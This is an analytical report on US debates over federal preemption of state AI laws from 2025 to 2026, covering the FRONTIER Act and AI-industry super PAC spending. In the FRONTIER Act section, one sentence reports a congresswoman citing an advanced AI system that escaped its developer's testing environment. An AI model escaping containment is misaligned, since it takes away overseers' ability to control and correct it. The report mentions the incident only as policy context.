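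The largest companies' positions converged as the laws did. OpenAI, Google and Meta had fought SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI had wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, but welcomed the law once Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the New York version that borrowed California's wording. By 2026, both companies preferred that other states copy one text if Congress would not act.

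This is a sensible position for a company that wants uniform rules and doubts that Congress will pass them. Fifty copies of one mild law would save it nearly as much legal work as a federal statute. The arrangement also discourages stricter laws, since a governor can reject a tougher bill just for departing from the model. But it is much weaker than preemption, because any legislature can add to the model, as Illinois did with its audits.

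SB 53 itself contains ceiling preemption, barring California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Few cities were likely to try, and the case for one rule is strong when a company trains a single model for the whole country. The same argument supports having Congress set the rule instead of the states.

### The defence bill

Congressional Republicans tried again that autumn to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, using the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy bill. Congress passes one every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Quinlan (2025) reported on November 19, in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, that Republicans were circulating the preemption language. President Trump had publicly urged them to put it in the defence bill.

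On November 24, Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, that the sponsors had not published their text, and he thought the attempt would probably fail. Republican leaders dropped the provision from the defense bill in early December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it "controversial" and suggested that a White House compromise might leave states some room to regulate (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

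Unlike the summer's budget package, the defence bill needed sixty votes in the Senate, so Democrats could insist on removing the provision. Bullock concluded that any future moratorium would have a realistic chance only if it came with substantive federal rules.

He also made a historical argument about how wide preemption should be. The airline law of 1978 overrode state rules on fares and routes but did not touch state laws on airport zoning or damaged luggage. A ban on every state law regulating aeroplanes would have been unthinkable, he wrote, even though people had decades of experience with flying. Cities were the first to regulate electricity, states took over much of the job from 1907, and Congress did not claim interstate wholesale sales until 1935. Nobody in the 1880s could have worked out that division of authority in advance. Bullock accepted that frontier AI development is largely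 a matter of interstate commerce, and he would let Congress override the states on it. But he wanted the override to be about as wide as the accompanying federal rules. A federal law on transparency and whistleblowers, for example, should preempt state laws on those two subjects but not state laws on self-driving cars.

His history is a good argument against a broad ten-year ban. It is less useful on timing, as he partly admits, because early rules for a new technology can also become entrenched, and corrective laws are harder to get through Congress now than in 1935.

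### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed directly at state AI laws. It gave several agencies work to do:

- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had ninety days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that made AI models change truthful outputs.
- Commerce was also to deny certain broadband money to states with such laws, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
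- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to consider federal standards or legal interpretations that would displace state rules.
- White House advisers were to draft a preemptive law for Congress, which was not to override state laws on child safety or on states' own use of AI.

An executive order directs federal officials. It cannot void a state statute, because the Supremacy Clause gives that force to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that a presidential memorandum could not make Texas set aside its own court rules. State AI laws therefore remained in force the day after Trump signed the order, and each part of the order depended on some other legal authority.

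Without a federal AI statute to enforce, the task force's lawyers had to rely mainly on the Constitution to challenge state laws. They could argue that a state may not unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not legislated. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which were raised in other states. The lawyers could also argue that mandatory disclosures violate companies' freedom of speech. That argument is a more serious threat to laws like SB 53 that consist mostly of disclosure requirements, though courts usually allow governments to require factual safety information from businesses.

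Agencies could displace state law by regulation only where Congress had given them that power, and neither commission had an AI statute to administer. The funding threat had a similar weakness. The broadband money, roughly $20 billion, was what remained after states had planned their networks, and it came from the fund that Cruz had tied to the moratorium. Congress had not made that money conditional on AI policy, and in 2018 a federal appeals court had ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without authority from Congress.

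A weak legal threat can still influence legislators, as Arizona's cities learned when the state threatened their revenue. This threat had limited effect. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. In spring 2026 the vendor blog Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Commerce's evaluation of state laws was overdue, so agencies still lacked the official list that the funding conditions depended on.

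### The March 2026 framework

The advisers' proposals for Congress came out on March 20, 2026. They were recommendations and had no legal force. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, connects the proposals and the House draft that followed to the December order.

The framework called on Congress to bar states from regulating how companies develop AI and from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would keep their general laws against fraud, child-protection laws, zoning powers and rules for government use of AI. The framework opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

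The White House's request was narrower than the 2025 moratorium and had more exceptions, several of which answered objections that had helped defeat the moratorium. But the White House still offered little regulation of frontier developers to replace the state laws it wanted to preempt. Not all Republicans agreed with that approach. Senator Blackburn, whose withdrawal had ended the July compromise, drafted a broad bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which paired preemption with new grounds for suing AI companies.

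### Colorado rewrites its law

Trump's order criticized only one specific state law, Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it could force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups. The legislature had already met in a special session in August 2025 and postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to block the act, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring some discrimination and permitting more. The act made companies responsible for guarding against unequal outcomes but exempted AI used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department's argument did not depend on any federal AI policy, so the order itself added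 little to the government's legal position.

No court ruled on the merits. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. It removes companies' general duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirement to assess their systems' impact every year. It requires companies to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result, and give them a chance to correct their data and ask for human review.

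The White House could reasonably count this as a success, but the federal lawsuit was probably not the main cause. Governor Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the original act, businesses had lobbied against it for two years, and legislators had failed to agree on a replacement in 2025. The June deadline would have forced a decision anyway. The suit made inaction riskier and may have weakened the consumer groups that wanted to keep more of the original act.

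### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It was one of the first bipartisan proposals to combine preemption with federal safety rules for frontier models. Two days earlier, the administration had set up voluntary reviews of new models. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies.

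The draft would have barred states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still apply their general laws and regulate how people deployed and used AI. Their attorneys general could also enforce the new federal rules.

In return, companies would have taken on federal duties close to those in SB 53 and had to use licensed auditors, which neither California nor New York requires. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire an independent verification organisation within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would have seen unredacted records and judged both whether the developer had obeyed the rules and whether its precautions were adequate. Fines could have reached $1 million for each day of a violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this might have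 been lighter than the state penalties, because under state law several violations on one day could each draw a separate fine. A single breach that lasted a month, though, could have drawn $30 million in federal fines.

It was less clear which state laws "specifically" regulate development. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office listed California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarking AI-generated content, as provisions that would be preempted. The office described the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", a distinction the draft did not make. Laws that cover both the design and the use of AI would have been hard to classify. A rule about how companies offer chatbots to children would probably have survived, but one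 that required retraining the chatbot might not have.

The sponsors of the draft Great American AI Act argued for consistency and speed. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would hold the country back against China and do little for consumers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Trahan presented the draft as a way to bring real accountability to the most powerful systems.

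Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because Congress would be limiting state action while the technology was changing quickly. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI also opposed the draft within hours.

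Steinhauser's test is close to Bullock's, and the June draft only partly met it. The draft would have replaced the state frontier laws with similar federal rules and stronger auditing. But its rules for developers were mainly about catastrophic risk, so they would have been no substitute for California's training-data disclosures, which were meant partly for artists and writers.

### The FRONTIER Act

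Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a shorter bill based on the draft's frontier provisions. Its preemption clause covers a narrower subject but has no expiry date.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws barred | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports |
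| Duration | Three years | Permanent |
| State powers expressly kept | General laws, rules on deployment and use, enforcement of the federal rules | General laws, rules on deployment and use, protection of minors, government purchasing and use |
| Audits | Every six months by a licensed auditor, for large developers | Every year for large developers; continuing review by a licensed auditor for the very largest |
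| Federal power to halt a model | None reported | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |

The bill sorts developers by revenue and AI spending as well as computing power. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The auditor of a very large developer must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who may suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals, and breaking an order can cost $10 million a day. This power would be stronger than any in the three state laws. However, the bill would stop every other federal official, including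 the president, from restricting a model on those grounds.

In three places the preemption clause would probably cause disputes:

First, the FRONTIER Act bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" but does not define "new". California could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not new. The sponsors clearly intend to cover such duties, since the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. A judge who starts from the wording might still side with California.

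Second, the clause protects more companies than the bill regulates. The federal duties begin at 10^26 operations, but the bar on state law covers developers of AI models of any size. A state could not make a smaller company disclose how it handles a dangerous biology model, and the federal disclosure rules would not apply to that company either. The gap could grow because developers are learning to get the same ability from less computing, and the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

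Third, the FRONTIER Act expressly bars state laws on disclosure, auditing and incident reports, but not the strongest kind of state safety law, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. New York's legislature first passed a bill with such a ban, which the June draft would have blocked. The Act's savings clause doesn't protect these bans, because it protects state rules on use but not duties on training or release. Courts would have to decide whether a ban obstructed the federal scheme.

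The changes won over some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional statements. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, praised the narrower preemption and strong auditing. Representative Houchin now put more weight on risk, pointing out that an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, argued that supporters needed a bill that could pass this Congress, even an imperfect one.

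Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objects that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The second objection is strong because the June draft had included protection for employees, and regulators depend on insiders to learn what companies leave out of their reports. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive because they fall outside the three barred subjects.

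LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors and shows the bill, H.R. 9925, pending in committee since July 23.

### Shields against lawsuits

Several proposals would have limited injured people's right to sue, which preemption of regulations does not necessarily affect. The earliest federal one was the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It would have protected developers from suits over errors their products made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals used them, if the developers published technical information about the model and how they meant it to behave. Lummis reasoned that a professional who knows a tool's limits should answer for relying on it. That is a fair division of responsibility when the published information is good enough to judge the tool by, but it works poorly when neither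 the user nor the developer could have predicted the error.

Two state bills went further. California's SB 813, in its original 2025 form, offered a defence in injury suits to developers whose models passed a private certification. In 2026 OpenAI supported Illinois SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least a hundred people or did $1 billion of damage. The protection would have applied only to developers that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Neither bill became law, and Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires audits.

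The SB 3444 conditions would have added very little to OpenAI's obligations, since SB 53 already required similar reports. Supporters of SB 3444 could say the threat of one ruinous verdict might drive careful companies out of the field. But the bill would have excused ordinary negligence, which is the most likely way for a developer to contribute to a catastrophe.

The White House's recommendation about third parties resembles the gun industry's 2005 immunity more closely. Both assume that a company should not be liable for a stranger's crime. But an AI developer keeps some control after the sale. A company that runs its model on its own servers can often see how a customer uses it and refuse a request, which a gun maker can't do after a pistol is sold. A rule that ignored this difference would shield a developer from liability even if it had noticed a crime in progress and done nothing.

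The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed auditor "immune from suit and liability under Federal and State law" for losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The one exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove in federal court by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that had followed the government's rules would have a complete defence.

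There is a practical case for this protection, since an auditor might earn a few million dollars from a client whose model could do billions of dollars of damage, and insurers might otherwise refuse to cover it. But a careless auditor would have little to fear from victims. The main deterrent left would be losing its licence, which the bill requires if the auditor approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected.

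The bill gives developers no such immunity. Its savings clause for general laws should preserve ordinary negligence and product-liability suits. Defence lawyers might still invoke the preemption clause against claims that a developer failed to warn the public, because the Supreme Court had held a month earlier, in the Roundup case, that a tort duty to warn can be a state "requirement". The two statutes are worded differently, and the savings clause weakens the argument here. An explicit sentence preserving damages suits, like the one in the 2009 tobacco act, would have removed the doubt.

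Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley proposed a rival bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, create a federal right to sue over defective ones and let states provide stronger protection.

### The next Congress

By the autumn of 2026, most participants in Washington accepted that a federal AI law should contain actual rules for frontier developers, but they still disagreed about whether those rules should limit what states can do. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, had proposed a frontier framework. Londono (2026) responded for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, arguing that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it were "a unifying, preemptive statute". He thought the country's experience with other digital technologies had shown that a patchwork of state laws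 was costly and confusing.

Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19, two weeks after the midterm elections. The House proposal comes from Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Congress would set minimum national safety requirements, and states could keep stronger ones. Maloy's support matters because Utah's Republicans have defended their state's AI laws against Washington before. The sponsors have published only an outline, without the wording that would decide which state laws count as stronger.

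Companies would get less from a federal floor than from the FRONTIER Act because they would still have to track fifty legislatures, although a good one might reduce the pressure for new state laws. Supporters of state authority would give up nothing, which is probably why the sponsors could attract safety advocates but may struggle to win industry's backing.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In the Lawfare analysis *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result won't end the patchwork of state AI laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it in the last weeks of the session. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to start again in committees with Democratic chairs.

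A ceiling without strong federal duties now has little chance. A floor faces obstacles too, since Senate Republicans can block it with 41 votes and Trump, who has spent more than a year trying to override state AI laws, could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. A compromise would probably look like the FRONTIER Act with tighter limits on its preemption clause. Democrats are divided on that too, since three of them sponsored the bill but their party's AI commission had opposed the draft it came from.

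## Campaign money and industry-funded groups in AI politics, 2025–2026

### The crypto industry's method

While Congress argued about preemption, AI companies and their investors raised money to influence the next congressional elections. Most of it went to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to such committees and related nonprofits before the midterms. The Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on election money, argues that these donors were copying the cryptocurrency industry.

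Crypto companies had built their political network around a super PAC called Fairshake. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), its method was to raise a very large fund, punish candidates who favoured regulation the industry opposed, and support allies or possible allies in both parties.

Much of the method's power comes from members' fear that the committee will spend against them. Suppose a fund has $100 million and defeating one member of Congress costs $10 million. The fund can target only ten of the 535 members, but no member knows in advance who the ten will be. A member with no strong views on crypto may decide that opposing the industry isn't worth the risk.

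The threat works only if politicians believe that money decides races. That was easy to believe after 2024, when Fairshake spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and he lost. The 2026 results damaged Fairshake's reputation. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, reports that Fairshake and its sister committees spent more than $170 million of their roughly $260 million fund, and several of the best-known candidates they backed lost. Brown won back a Senate seat even though the committees had spent $40 million supporting his opponent, Jon Husted.

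### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the main AI version of Fairshake, launched in August 2025, a few weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) lists its first backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. They committed an initial $100 million. Josh Vlasto, one of the two strategists in charge, had been Fairshake's chief spokesperson. The network began in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio, and the first three have since enacted frontier safety laws.

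Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. Its founders are Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman whose group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, attacked this year's federal preemption bills.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on state laws | One light national rulebook that overrides them | No federal override without adequate federal safeguards |
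| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Committee that backs Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee that backs Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Leading the Future makes the familiar argument against a patchwork of state laws, which Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, summarises as a fear that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China. Its rival, Public First, opposes preemption only conditionally. When Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026, it described the nonprofit as opposing federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*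 (2026). Both networks support some rules, including protections for children online, and disagree mainly about how much Congress should have to enact before it overrides the states.

Published totals for Leading the Future vary widely. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), it announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, while the main committee had taken in $25 million in the first quarter. In June, press reports said it had raised more than $75 million. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) reports that by November federal filings showed $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. An announced total can include pledges and money for nonprofits, which don't appear in a super PAC's filings, so the filings are the safer guide to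 what the committees could spend on elections.

Both networks tailored their ads to the voters they wanted to reach. Koltai, who examined more than 300 online video campaigns, found that Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" while American Mission promoted a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees did much the same in Texas, supporting a Republican and a Democrat with opposite messages about President Trump. None of these ads mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Gober before the March primary, and that the closest it came to mentioning AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

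Talking about whatever wins the race makes sense for a committee that wants a grateful member of Congress. But it also means that voters in these races were rarely asked to choose between the two networks' policies.

### Money for state races

Jenkins reports that Meta set up two super PACs in August and September 2025 and was prepared to spend tens of millions of dollars on each. Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California works in that state, and the American Technology Excellence Project works in others. Both support candidates for state office, and state legislators write most AI law. Encode AI, a youth-led group that favours regulation, had started a California committee that summer with about $120,000.

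Leading the Future also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida. In Delaware, a new group linked to the AI industry bought a burst of ads in the Democratic primary for attorney general, according to *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026). In most states with AI laws, the attorney general decides whether to enforce them.

Money and pressure did not always work at the state level. The White House had pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he made a point of criticising AI super PACs and won his June race for the state Senate.

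### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Leading the Future made him its main target. Politico described the strategy as attacking him so harshly that other politicians would avoid regulating AI.

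According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which would leave about $13 million for Public First. Press counts from early June put the total for all groups at only about $12 million.

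These figures differ partly because of timing, since Public First seems to have spent a lot in the last two weeks. They also cover different groups. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, committed $3.5 million to help Bores, and a committee with money from teachers' unions also helped him on a smaller scale. Some counts also include an ad attacking one of Bores's rivals as support for him, while others may not. In both later counts, Public First outspent Leading the Future by more than three to two.

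Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, also a state assembly member. The result does not show that the industry's money beat him, because his side had more money. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not choose an opponent of regulation over a supporter. Other possible explanations for the loss are that the field included Jack Schlossberg, a Kennedy grandson, and that as of February only 12 percent of the contributions to Bores's own campaign had come from within the district.

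Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate. The next day, Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that the network's silence was remarkable and said, "I think they know they were not responsible for it." Calvin was on the opposing side, but the silence is still odd for a group that wanted to make an example of Bores.

The loss is no better as evidence that Public First's spending works, since the group spent at least $13 million trying to elect the country's best-known sponsor of an AI safety law.

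If the attack was meant to warn other politicians, there is little public sign that it deterred them. Illinois enacted a frontier law with stronger audit rules than New York's. Bores told the Intercept he thought the money had made AI a more prominent issue, and by October, Sledge was noticing general-election candidates competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI regulation. Any private effect is harder to judge, because a legislator who quietly decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. The effect of Florida's fines on local gun ordinances is hard to measure for the same reason.

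### The general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, more than 40 percent of it on Bores's race. By late October they had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge calculated that 5 percent of their direct spending, or roughly $3 million, had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future was keeping $31 million in reserve in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and it still had $34 million in late October.

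Sledge and the campaign-finance observers he interviewed think the networks held back because the public had turned against AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That is probably part of the reason, but a modest contribution to a candidate in a safe seat also earns goodwill at no risk. Leading the Future, for example, spent about $259,000 in support of Jay Obernolte, the main Republican author of this year's preemption bills.

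Sledge suggested another reason, that a few allies who can block regulation may be as useful to an industry as allies who can pass laws. This is true for a company that wants Congress to leave it alone, but less true for one that wants preemption, because Congress has to pass a law to override the states. Forty-one friendly senators could block a federal safety bill, but they could not override state laws.

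The final total was about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's second article, which relies on a tracker run by the writer Molly White. This is about $20 million more than the two networks had spent by late October. The difference probably comes from spending in the last week of the campaign and by groups outside the networks.

The largest spending on a competitive seat was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on behalf of Darline Graham, a Republican. She had taken over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. After she said at an August debate, "We need to build data centers," her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, began calling her "Data Center Darline". An ad from a group supporting Democratic candidates told voters that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign" (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These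 are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Graham lost the election.

That race shows a limit of the 5 percent figure. Sledge used independent ratings to decide which races were contested, and South Carolina had long been safe for Republicans. The Graham money alone came to about 6 percent of the year's $79 million.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that had a winner by the next morning. The side backed by crypto and AI committees lost nine of them. The committees spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the $250 million in her title came from crypto, so her figures mainly reflect Fairshake's results.

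Some of the donors' allies seem to have lost confidence in political spending. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million, enough to start spending again in 2028.

### The Democratic wave and the data-centre votes

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. That may be true, but Democrats did well almost everywhere. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats won a Senate seat in Texas and flipped six others, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio and South Carolina. Musk had put more than $200 million into the Texas race alone. It was not unusual that night for a Republican to lose after heavy outside spending, and the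 source of the money is not necessarily the reason.

A comparison of the two AI networks supports the same conclusion. If voters had been judging candidates on AI, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Their party seems to have mattered much more than their position on AI.

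The issue and the party are partly linked, though. *Newsweek* scored members of Congress from one (sceptic) to five (booster). On data centres, Rouhandeh reports, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Anger about data centres would therefore tend to help Democrats, and could have been one cause of the wave. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by comparing the swing in places with a proposed data centre with the swing in similar places without one.

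The ballot measures are cleaner evidence because people were voting on data centres, not on a candidate or a party. According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state measures on the same day. A good election for Democrats might have tipped a few close votes, but it can't easily explain such a lopsided result. The measures are not a random sample, because people put such questions on the ballot where opposition is already strong, but even organised local campaigns usually lose more often than one time in 41.

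These results are much weaker evidence about preemption, because a person can vote against a data centre over noise, water use or electricity prices without having a view on safety reports from frontier developers. The measures also used local power over land, which the White House framework of March 2026 would not have preempted.

### What the polls asked

Polls find widespread worry about AI, but the questions and the sponsors differ:

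- Gallup asked about building AI data centres in the respondent's own area, and about 70 percent of Americans were opposed. Campaign Legal Center reports that they mostly cited the environment and quality of life.
- CNN found in September 2026 that more than 75 percent had fears and concerns about the growth of AI, according to Rouhandeh.
- OnMessage Public Strategies found that 83 percent of voters were concerned about AI development. Mitchell (2026), in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*, names the sponsor as the Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-family coalition that planned to spend at least eight figures that year on protecting children from AI.
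- The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, published a poll in September 2025 showing strong support for such rules in both parties, according to Jenkins.

Gallup and CNN had no policy to promote, so their figures deserve more weight than those from the two advocacy groups. But all four point in the same direction, and the advocacy groups' results do not look out of line.

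None of these figures measures opinion on preemption. Someone worried about AI might want one strict federal law, strict laws in every state, or both. Answers would also depend heavily on how the question was worded. Many people would probably support "a single national standard for AI" and oppose "stopping your state from enforcing its AI laws", although Congress could do both with one clause. Tobacco companies exploited the same ambiguity in California in 1994, when their callers asked voters about a uniform state law restricting smoking. A fair question would have to describe both what the federal law requires and what it takes away from the states.

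### Who has to say where the money came from

A front group has a hidden or barely disclosed sponsor, as the tobacco industry's front groups did. Critics apply the term to many AI organisations, but only some of them fit it.

Leading the Future's super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the network named its founders at its launch, and journalists have covered both at length. Names such as Think Big and American Mission don't indicate a connection to AI, but a curious voter could find the sponsors in a few minutes. The same is true of Public First's super PACs and Meta's two committees.

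In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate Think Big and American Mission over their payments to two Delaware companies. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big had reported paying 96.8 percent of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had paid 94.4 percent, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that the two companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

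The Center alleges that the companies passed the money on to established suppliers, whom the law requires the committees to name. It suggests the suppliers may not have wanted either party to know they were also working for the other. If the allegation is right, the committees broke a reporting rule. The companies are still not front groups, because they do not campaign or claim to represent anybody, and they conceal who received the money, not who gave it.

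The nonprofits are harder to classify because the law does not require them to name their donors. Build American AI's tie to Leading the Future has never been secret, so the organisation itself does not fit the definition of a front group well, but some of its methods come closer. *Wired* reported in May 2026 that it was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. The next month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, connected it to a set of fake accounts. One of them, "@JonathanDoomer", posed as a real critic of AI and posted pro-China opinions and memes that promoted violence. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy, which does not clearly deny involvement. The account worked as a small front group, but one meant to discredit the side it pretended to support.

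Public First Action has no equivalent of that episode on record, but it also keeps most of its donors private. Anthropic disclosed its own gifts, which had reached $40 million by November, and stipulated that the group could not use them for elections. Koltai found that Public First Action had given its three super PACs $24.3 million. If the group respected Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors, few of whom are publicly known. Carson has said only that they include employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's gifts may still have made the election spending easier by funding policy work, which would free other donations for campaigns. Public First Action is open about its leaders, its aims and its largest known donor, so it is not a front group either. But its network relies on a good deal of anonymous money while asking AI companies for more transparency.

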